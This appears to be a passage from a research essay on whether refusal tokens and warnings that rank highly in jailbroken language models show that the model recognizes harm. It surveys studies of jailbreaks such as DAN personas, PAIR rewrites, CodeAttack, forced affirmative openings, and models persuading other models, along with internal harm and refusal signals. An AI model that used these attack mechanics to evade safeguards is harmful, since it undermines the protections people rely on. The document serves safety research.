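Awkward wording might not matter much for detection if it raised the loss equally after harmful and harmless text. For example, if "not allowed and harmful" had a loss of about 4 after harmful text and 12 after harmless text, a threshold of 8 would separate the two very well. Zhao and colleagues call "illegal and unethical" the best phrase for detection because its loss was lowest, but they compared the phrases only on harmful answers. Choosing the best detector would also require each phrase's loss on harmless answers.

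"Illegal and unethical" is also a stock phrase in refusals. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), a study of jailbreaks on reasoning models, includes "is illegal and unethical" in the list of strings it uses to recognize refusals. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) found the same words by looking for tokens that became more likely when they added a refusal direction to a model's activations. Adding this direction made the model refuse even harmless instructions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top tokens at the first position of the response were "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they included the first seven positions, the top tokens shifted to words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

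The instructions in that comparison were harmless, so these words accompanied refusal rather than danger in the request. A low disclaimer loss could therefore mean that the answer describes a crime, that the model is partly inclined to refuse, or both. The loss worked well on Mistral even though that model has a weak tendency to refuse, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

The phrase is also narrower than harm. Cruel advice can be legal, and crossing an empty street against the lights may be illegal but hurts no one. To see whether the loss tracks harm or illegality, researchers could apply the same test to text that is harmful but legal and to text that is illegal but harmless. AdvBench, the source of most of the attack prompts here, can't separate the two well because so many of its requests are about crimes.

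### Warnings without a lead-in

SafeProbing supplies the first half of the warning. In free generation, the model would have to produce that half too, so the probability of the full warning is the probability of the first half multiplied by the probability of the second half given the first.

Suppose "Note that this is" has a probability of one in 100,000 after a harmful sentence. Even at a loss of 0.07, where the ending has a probability of about 81%, the full warning would have a probability of less than one in 100,000. In the middle of a list of instructions, the next instruction is usually far more likely than a warning, which is the autoregressive consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe. Random checkpoints also often fall mid-sentence, where almost nobody would write "Note that this is".

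A warning could also start with "However", "Please" or a new paragraph, so a low probability for the lead-in wouldn't prove that warnings are unlikely in general. But SafeProbing measures only how likely the ending is after the lead-in. Its results show that a warning is often a likely way to finish a sentence that already sounds like a warning, not whether disclaimer tokens rank high in the middle of an uninterrupted harmful answer.

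Forced text can distort measurements in other ways too. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measures an internal harm signal at the start of responses to harmful prompts. The signal was 2.80 when nothing was forced and 0.22 after the jailbreak opening "Sure, here is". That drop can't simply be read as an effect of the attack, because the signal depended on the words at that position and fell even further, to −0.82, after the opening "Here's a fun fact:". SafeProbing avoids the simplest form of this problem by using the same lead-in every time, so its losses can be compared with each other, but not with probabilities from uninterrupted text.

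The closest test of free continuation comes from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, had it write long answers, and placed the first part of each answer in another model's response. They then let the second model continue freely and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 refused 0% to 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests.

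Zhang and colleagues then inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn after the same harmful text. This raised the refusal rate to between 79.2% and 93.6%, even though the tokens contain no question about harm and no part of a warning. The model still refused at most 0.6% of the time on each of seven ordinary benchmarks, and it refused 6.2% of XSTest's safe questions.

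So a model that almost never refuses in the middle of a harmful answer can usually refuse when given what looks like the start of a new response. This fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. But the test counts only refusals that appear in the text, so it would have missed a refusal token that ranked second at every step. The harmful text also came from a different model, and a search for phrases like "I cannot" would miss many warnings.

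Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast inside the models. A simple classifier trained on activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless responses more than 99.5% of the time, but it did substantially worse at the last token of the response itself. Some of the signal that prompted tests detect may therefore form only after the prompt is inserted.

Li and colleagues looked for safety tokens in Llama 3 8B's ordinary answers to harmless instructions, instead of in refusals, and found that the tokens the refusal direction raised most were mainly paragraph breaks. So even pushing a model directly towards refusal doesn't necessarily make refusal words likely once a helpful answer has started. A paragraph break might be the first step towards changing course, but searching for "Sorry" would miss it.

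### Refusal signals during reasoning

Reasoning models also let researchers look past the first token without adding any text. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) followed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through their chains of thought. At each position, they took the logarithm of the kind of ratio that Bach and colleagues used for diffusion models, with refusal tokens in the numerator and compliance tokens in the denominator. They calculated this log-ratio from the final logits and from the activations before and after each part of the network, to see which parts raised it. Their main measure is how much more the MLP layers, which process each position separately, raised the log-ratio for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

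This measure stayed low a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the visible answer. With reasoning turned off, it was 13.94 at the same point. Throughout the reasoning, a simple classifier could still use the models' activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though less well in the middle than at the start and end.

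*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the activations of reasoning traces. Activations from traces that led to refusal and those from traces that led to compliance were far apart at the first position, moved closer together during the reasoning and separated again near its end.

In both studies, the refusal signal is strongest where a response or its visible answer begins. Zhang and colleagues' inserted tokens also bring refusals back at that point. But a chain of thought differs from a harmful answer. Its middle may discuss the request from several sides, and "Sorry" probably won't score highly until the model starts to address the user. Words such as "illegal" might well be likely in that middle section, and a list of refusal tokens could miss them.

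Diffusion models fill in positions in any order, so they could place a refusal anywhere. Wang and colleagues tracked where "sorry" and "can't" ranked first on harmful prompts, without forcing either word. The words ranked first mostly in the opening 2% to 8% of positions. This is consistent with the models having learned to put refusals at the start of an answer, and it gives no sign that refusal words remain strong candidates throughout. The two words provide little evidence about warnings, which are more natural later in an answer.

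### Warnings that models write unprompted

A warning that appears in an uninterrupted answer was selected during decoding, so under greedy decoding each of its tokens must have ranked first when it was chosen. This is stronger evidence that warnings stay likely mid-answer than a high probability after a forced lead-in.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, looked for such warnings in models that accept images. They paired openly harmful text requests with images, which made the models more likely to comply, and searched the harmful answers for keywords about risk, illegality or ethics. On all three datasets, a substantial fraction of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers contained these keywords. They conclude that the model recognizes the harmful intent but fails to refuse.

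The count shows that harmful answers and warnings often occur together, but not where in the answer the warnings appear or how often the same keywords appear in harmless answers on similar subjects. A keyword can also be part of the harmful content, since instructions for a crime may mention the law to explain how to avoid it.

Some disclaimers may just repeat the prompt. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), reasoning models tried to talk other models into harmful answers. Some of the easily persuaded models added phrases such as "for educational purposes" or "this is fictional" to their answers. But the attackers had presented their requests as educational or research-related in about 69% of cases and as hypothetical in about 66%. A model that writes "for educational purposes" after being told the same thing may only be staying consistent with the conversation.

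## Does a high-ranked refusal token show that the model recognizes harm?

Xu and colleagues took high-ranked refusal tokens as a sign that a jailbroken model is still aware of the attack. Zhao and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the warnings that become likely during harmful answers. On this interpretation, the model represents the request as harmful, which raises the probability of "Sorry", but the jailbreak raises the probability of "Sure" even more.

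A refusal token could rank high for at least two reasons other than the model recognizing harm. Chat models may generally favor refusal wording at the start of a response because their training used those openings so often. Words such as "bomb" or "kill" may also raise the rank of refusal tokens, whether or not the request is dangerous. All three explanations can be partly true, but they predict different rankings for refusal tokens.

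| Case | Recognition | Habit | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | Low | As high as for harmful prompts | Low |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Low | As high as for other prompts | High |
| Harmful prompts in disguised wording | High, if the model works out the meaning | As high as for other prompts | Low |
| Base models | Possibly higher after harmful prompts | Low after all prompts | Possibly higher after alarming words |

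The last row is the least decisive, because a base model could represent harm without connecting it to "Sorry". A low rank there wouldn't be evidence that the model fails to recognize harm.

### Harmless prompts

Habit alone can't explain high-ranked refusal tokens, because these tokens score higher after harmful prompts than after harmless ones. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) measured the logits of individual tokens at the start of Llama 2's responses to 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. With the best cutoff, the logit of "Sorry" alone correctly classified 81% of the prompts, compared with 78.5% for "I", 75.5% for "Cannot" and 50% for guessing.

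Hu and colleagues trained a detector on the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They tested it on 362 toxic and 4,721 harmless prompts. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, it caught 81% of the toxic ones. The safety classifier Llama Guard caught 50%, and the logit of "Cannot" alone caught 34%. They write that it is as though "some part of the LLM wants to refuse".

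The paper's results suggest that part of this doesn't depend on the model recognizing harm. A detector of the same kind built on GPT-2, a base model with no safety training, caught 41% of the toxic prompts, more than the logit of "Cannot" caught in Llama 2. GPT-2's first-token scores presumably reflect the subject and style of the prompt, and a detector trained on labeled examples can learn which subjects tend to be toxic. The Llama 2 detector wasn't simply measuring refusal wording either, since it gave large weights to "Cannot" and "Unable" but a weight near zero to "Sorry".

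The single-token results also mostly concern ordinary refusals. Llama 2 refuses most toxic prompts, so "Sorry" should score higher after them. Only 91 of the 362 toxic test prompts were jailbreaks, and some of the toxic prompts that the detector scored lowest were inconspicuous jailbreak attempts. Bach and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to attacks that succeed. In it, two attacks on diffusion models erased or reversed the gap between harmful and harmless requests.

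### Alarming words

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* separates harm from alarming vocabulary by sorting plain prompts into four groups of 120. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 1.5B refused each group and the group's average score from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A score of 1 means harmful.

| Prompts | Refused | Probe's harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
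| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.04 |

In these tests, a prompt's harmfulness affects refusal more than alarming words do, but both have an effect. A 100% refusal rate could hide an effect of alarming words on harmful prompts, so the study repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts with them.

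The separation isn't perfect, because a request for help with a crime can sound criminal without using any word on the study's list. Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, but the two harmless groups came from different datasets, so the gap between 59% and 8% may partly reflect other differences between those datasets.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, better isolated the effect of vocabulary by changing one word at a time. When they added an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also took harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless-sounding synonym. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed them by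 at most 2. The synonyms preserved the meaning of each request, so refusals can't have fallen because the requests became less dangerous.

The effect of adding a word is harder to interpret than the effect of replacing one, because an added word can change how the model interprets the request. Zhang and colleagues appended ten words with especially strong effects, mostly sexual or violent terms, to harmless prompts. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have recognized harm in a request that the user didn't make.

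Kim and Kim showed how training can create such a cue. They fine-tuned five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful queries. For each version, the training responses included a stock refusal only when the query contained one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal", and otherwise gave only a rationale. Each version then answered fewer harmless queries containing its chosen word, while its answers to other queries changed little. Since the harmful queries were the same for all five versions, the difference must come from which word appeared alongside the stock refusal.

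Still, alarming words don't explain all the variation among harmful prompts. In another experiment, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* weakened a forced affirmative opening until Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 harmful prompts and complied with 29. The probe's harm score predicted which prompts the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The number of alarming words and the length of the prompt did no better than chance. The sample is only 70 prompts, but the experiment compares the two explanations directly during an attack.

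### Disguised requests

If the model recognizes harm, refusal tokens should still rank high when an attacker hides the alarming words but leaves the meaning recoverable. Studies of disguised requests mostly measure internal activations, not token ranks. They suggest that harm and refusal are separate signals, and that an attack can suppress either one.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at two places in the prompt. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the last token of the instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they resembled those for other accepted instructions. The model computes the probabilities for its first response token at this second place, where the activations mostly reflect whether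 it is about to refuse. The rank of "Sorry" is therefore at best an indirect measure of whether the model recognizes harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless instructions.

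The first result is strong evidence for a harm signal, because a push towards refusal wording wouldn't produce "Certainly". The second is weaker evidence because "No" can also open a refusal, so the refusal direction might have preserved that answer even if the harm judgment changed. Swapping the two answer words would test this.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of successful jailbreak, first at the end of the prompt and then over the first 32 tokens of the response.

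| Attack | Harm signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Both signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns a persona | High | Low | Strong |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Low | High | Strong |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

With PAIR, the refusal signal was high although the harm signal was low, so something other than recognized harm must have raised it. With DAN, the harm signal was present but the refusal signal was not. A refusal token such as "Sorry" might therefore rank high when the model has not recognized harm, and might not rank high when it has.

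Both signals returned once the model had begun answering, which Chua and colleagues interpret as the model recognizing what it is writing. But their harm direction for the response is the difference between activations during harmful and harmless answers, so it may partly reflect the subject of the text. The warnings in SafeProbing present the same difficulty.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller components using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They first found features that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They labeled those that mattered for all seven tested categories of harm as refusal features, and those particular to some categories as harm features.

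The most direct evidence that something related to harm raises a refusal token comes from suppressing the harm features. Doing so reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when random features were suppressed. It also lowered the probability of "I", the usual first token of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

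Yeo and colleagues then took harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset that were worded to look harmless. They used GPT-4o to turn each one back into an openly harmful request and kept the pairs in which the model being studied refused the open version. The table shows how much less active the features were for the disguised version.

| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
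|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% lower | 49% lower |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% lower | 30% lower |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% lower | 10% lower |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% lower | 5% lower |

When the jailbreak succeeded, Llama's harm features stayed nearly as active as before, which fits the recognition explanation well. Gemma fits it less well because its harm features lost half their activity. Some refusal activity remained in both models, as you'd expect if refusal tokens still ranked near the top, though the study didn't record ranks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also finds that activations align less with the refusal direction under jailbreak prompts.

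The label "harm features" may overstate what these features detect. Yeo and colleagues note that they often correspond to the word that activates them, such as "bomb". Such a feature could simply detect an alarming word, and rewording a request to look harmless would remove many such words. The drop in Gemma might then reflect a loss of surface cues. Even the link from harm features to "I" is compatible with this explanation.

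### Do probes detect harm or style?

Much of the internal evidence depends on probes or directions computed from two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. If the two sets also differ in style, a probe can learn to detect style rather than harm.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect harmful prompts can easily learn patterns in the wording instead of harmfulness. The study trained each probe on the activations of a model with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one set of harmful questions scored 99.5% on similar questions, 29% on HarmBench and 42% on AdvBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the prompt did nearly as well as the probes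 on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%.

They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama 3.1 8B probe wrongly classified about 79% of the harmless AdvBench versions as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased these versions, the error rate fell to 4%. The probes also wrongly classified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, which contain alarming words, as harmful.

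A bad probe doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of harm. Training finds whatever separates the two sets most easily, and a model could represent both a request's style and its danger. But high accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that the representation exists either.

Other probes did better on the same kind of test. The one in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* flagged only 12% of XSTest's safe questions, but it gave the unsafe questions an average score of just 0.49, and training it on more sources of harmful prompts raised the false alarm rate to 64%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness direction and tested it on prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2. It correctly classified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Persuasive prompts don't look much like plain harmful requests, so this result is better evidence of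 a general harm signal.

Yeo and colleagues tested a probe on disguised requests that had jailbroken the model, and it seems to have labeled 97% of them harmful on Llama. This is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because the test included only harmful prompts. A probe that called every prompt harmful would have scored even higher, and a probe trained on random features called nearly all of them harmful.

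### The refusal cliff

In reasoning models, a refusal signal can last through hundreds of tokens of thinking and then disappear. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that in models with poor safety scores, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for much of the reasoning, and then fell at the tokens that mark the end of the thinking. In models with good safety scores, such as Qwen3-Thinking, the score barely fell at those tokens or even rose.

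The study traces the fall to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Removing 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Cutting the thinking short also made the fall smaller and refusals more common. Both results suggest that the model was able to refuse and that something late in the process suppressed the refusal.

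The study goes further and claims that the high scores show recognition of harm. Its probe can't establish this, because it was trained on refused AdvBench requests and answered requests from an ordinary chat dataset. The two groups differ in harmfulness, style and whether the model refused, so a high score could reflect any of the three. The probe was also trained only on final tokens but used to score every position. That mismatch alone can't explain the fall in probe scores, since models with good safety scores end their thinking with similar markers and show little or no fall.

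*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives a reason to be careful about treating refusal as a judgment about harm. The study made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B begin its reasoning about one request with different first sentences and sampled 15 continuations from each. The average compliance score was 0.00 out of 1 when the first sentence was that "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, and 0.98 when it was that "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do so.

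Both sentences mention identity theft and stolen credit cards, so the subject and the alarming words can't explain the difference. The first sentence frames this as a user's request, which a chat model has learned it can refuse, and the second frames it as a problem to solve. The study chose prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so most requests are probably less sensitive to it than this one.

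### What a ranking can and can't establish

The best argument that the model recognizes harm is that refusal tokens, and the warning phrase in SafeProbing, become more likely when the content is harmful. A habit unrelated to the prompt's content would not produce either increase.

A defense that succeeds by amplifying refusal tokens provides much less evidence that the model recognizes harm. Qi and colleagues showed that forcing a response to open with a refusal makes even a base model refuse, so a model can complete a refusal that something else started. The completed refusal may even give a reason that sounds like a judgment about harm. When *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* added a refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations without changing the request, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

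The argument from rank also applies in reverse. When a model refuses, compliant openings often remain among its candidates, and random sampling sometimes picks them, as Howard and colleagues found. If a second-place "Sorry" shows that a complying model really judges the request harmful, then a second-place "Sure" should show that a refusing model really judges it harmless. The same model could then judge the same request harmful or harmless, depending on which token happened to rank first. The ranking only orders tokens by how likely they are to come next, so the second-place token is no better evidence of the model's judgment than the first-place one.

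Chat models answer most requests, so "Sure" or "Here" may rank high after almost any of them. A high-ranked "Sorry" would be more surprising if it rarely occurs after harmless requests, but we can't tell how often it does from the ranking for one harmful request.

Suppose a refusal token is in the top five for 90% of harmful requests inside a certain jailbreak, and for 60% of harmless requests inside the same jailbreak. If half of all the requests are harmful, then a request with a refusal token in the top five has a probability of being harmful of only

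$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.60} = 0.60$$

If the figure for harmless requests were 5% instead of 60%, the probability would be about 0.95. The rank for the harmful request would be the same in both cases.

Even a score of 0.95 would show only that the ranking contains information about harm. A list of alarming words or GPT-2 can also provide such information. It counts as recognition only if it still tracks the meaning of the request when the wording and the usual subjects change.

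Evidence from base models limits both of the other explanations. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so chat training can't be the only source of refusal wording, though it does seem to make that wording much more likely. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* blocked attention from the early part of the response to a forced affirmative opening, which made the compliant continuation less likely. About 24% of the probability this freed went to refusal tokens in the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 3% in the base version. In the chat version, refusals rose from 3% to 24% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 4% on harmless ones. Chat training had taught the model to fall back on refusals, mainly when the prompt was harmful.

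### Recognizing harm and caring about it

Even clear evidence that a model recognizes harm would be weak evidence that it cares about harm, in the sense of being disposed to avoid it. Llama Guard can label a request as dangerous, but we don't need to assume that it cares about harm to explain this. A model could use an accurate representation of harm to refuse, to write a warning or to give a more convincing harmful answer.

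A model can recognize harm without refusing. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but their internal harm signal barely changed, so they still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones.

A high-ranked "Sorry" can't show that a model cares about harm, because training on example refusals rewards the word whatever the model's reason for producing it. Evidence of caring would have to come from the model's choices in many situations, including ones where it can't refuse. For instance, researchers could give a model two ways to complete a task, one of which harms a bystander, and see which it picks when neither the instructions nor its training examples mention the harm.

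### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful first experiment would extend the four-group test to successful jailbreaks. Researchers would place each request inside the same jailbreak, vary whether the request is harmful and whether it contains alarming words, and fit

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refuse}}}{1 - P_{\text{refuse}}} = b + h \cdot \text{harm} + w \cdot \text{words}$$

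Here "harm" and "words" are each 1 or 0, and $P_{\text{refuse}}$ is the total probability of a broad set of refusal phrases. A large $h$ would suggest that the model recognizes harm, while a large $w$ would suggest that it responds to surface cues. If $b$ were high and both $h$ and $w$ were near zero, habit would be the best explanation.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* fitted a similar statistical model to predict whether plain prompts would be refused. For SmolLM2, the harm coefficient $h$ was 2.83 and the alarming-word coefficient $w$ was 0.55, so harm multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 17 and alarming words by about 1.7. The estimates for Qwen2.5 1.5B were 5.12 and 2.20, but that model refused every harmful prompt, so the data put little limit on how large $h$ could be. A jailbreak could change these numbers a lot.

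The choice of requests also matters. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compares a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, and Wang, Wei and colleagues' replacements are similar. These pairs keep the grammar fixed but change the danger and the alarming word together, so they can't show which of the two the model responds to. A better pair would use nearly the same words with different meanings, such as "How do I find out who poisoned my dog?" and "How do I poison a dog without anyone finding out?" Other pairs would replace the alarming words in a harmful request while keeping its meaning, as Zhang and colleagues did with harmless prompts.

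A second experiment would compare the ranking with the model's separate report on harm. For each jailbroken prompt, researchers could record the probability of a refusal, then ask the model in a new conversation whether the request could cause harm. They would tell it to use "Certainly" to mean yes in half the trials and "No" to mean yes in the other half. If refusal probability predicted the answers under both codes, even among prompts with similar vocabulary, a preference for refusal words would not easily explain the result. If it did not predict them, the result would be less informative, because the model may recognize harm when asked but not use that recognition otherwise.

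Researchers could also put harmless requests inside a jailbreak and push the model's activations in the harmfulness direction. If recognizing harm explains why "Sorry" ranks high, this push should raise its rank. If "Sorry" rose only when they pushed in the refusal direction, recognizing harm would not lead to refusal wording under that jailbreak, and a high-ranked "Sorry" would need another explanation.

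Habit is easiest to test through training. Researchers could start from one base model whose training data contains few refusals and make two chat models with the same number of example refusals. The refusals would follow harmful requests in the first model's training data and randomly chosen harmless requests in the second's. Researchers would then try the same jailbreaks on both models. If "Sorry" ranked equally high in both after harmful requests, its rank would reflect how often refusals appeared in training. If it ranked high only in the first, that model would have learned to link refusal to something in harmful requests, and the matched pairs could show whether that was the requests' meaning or their vocabulary.
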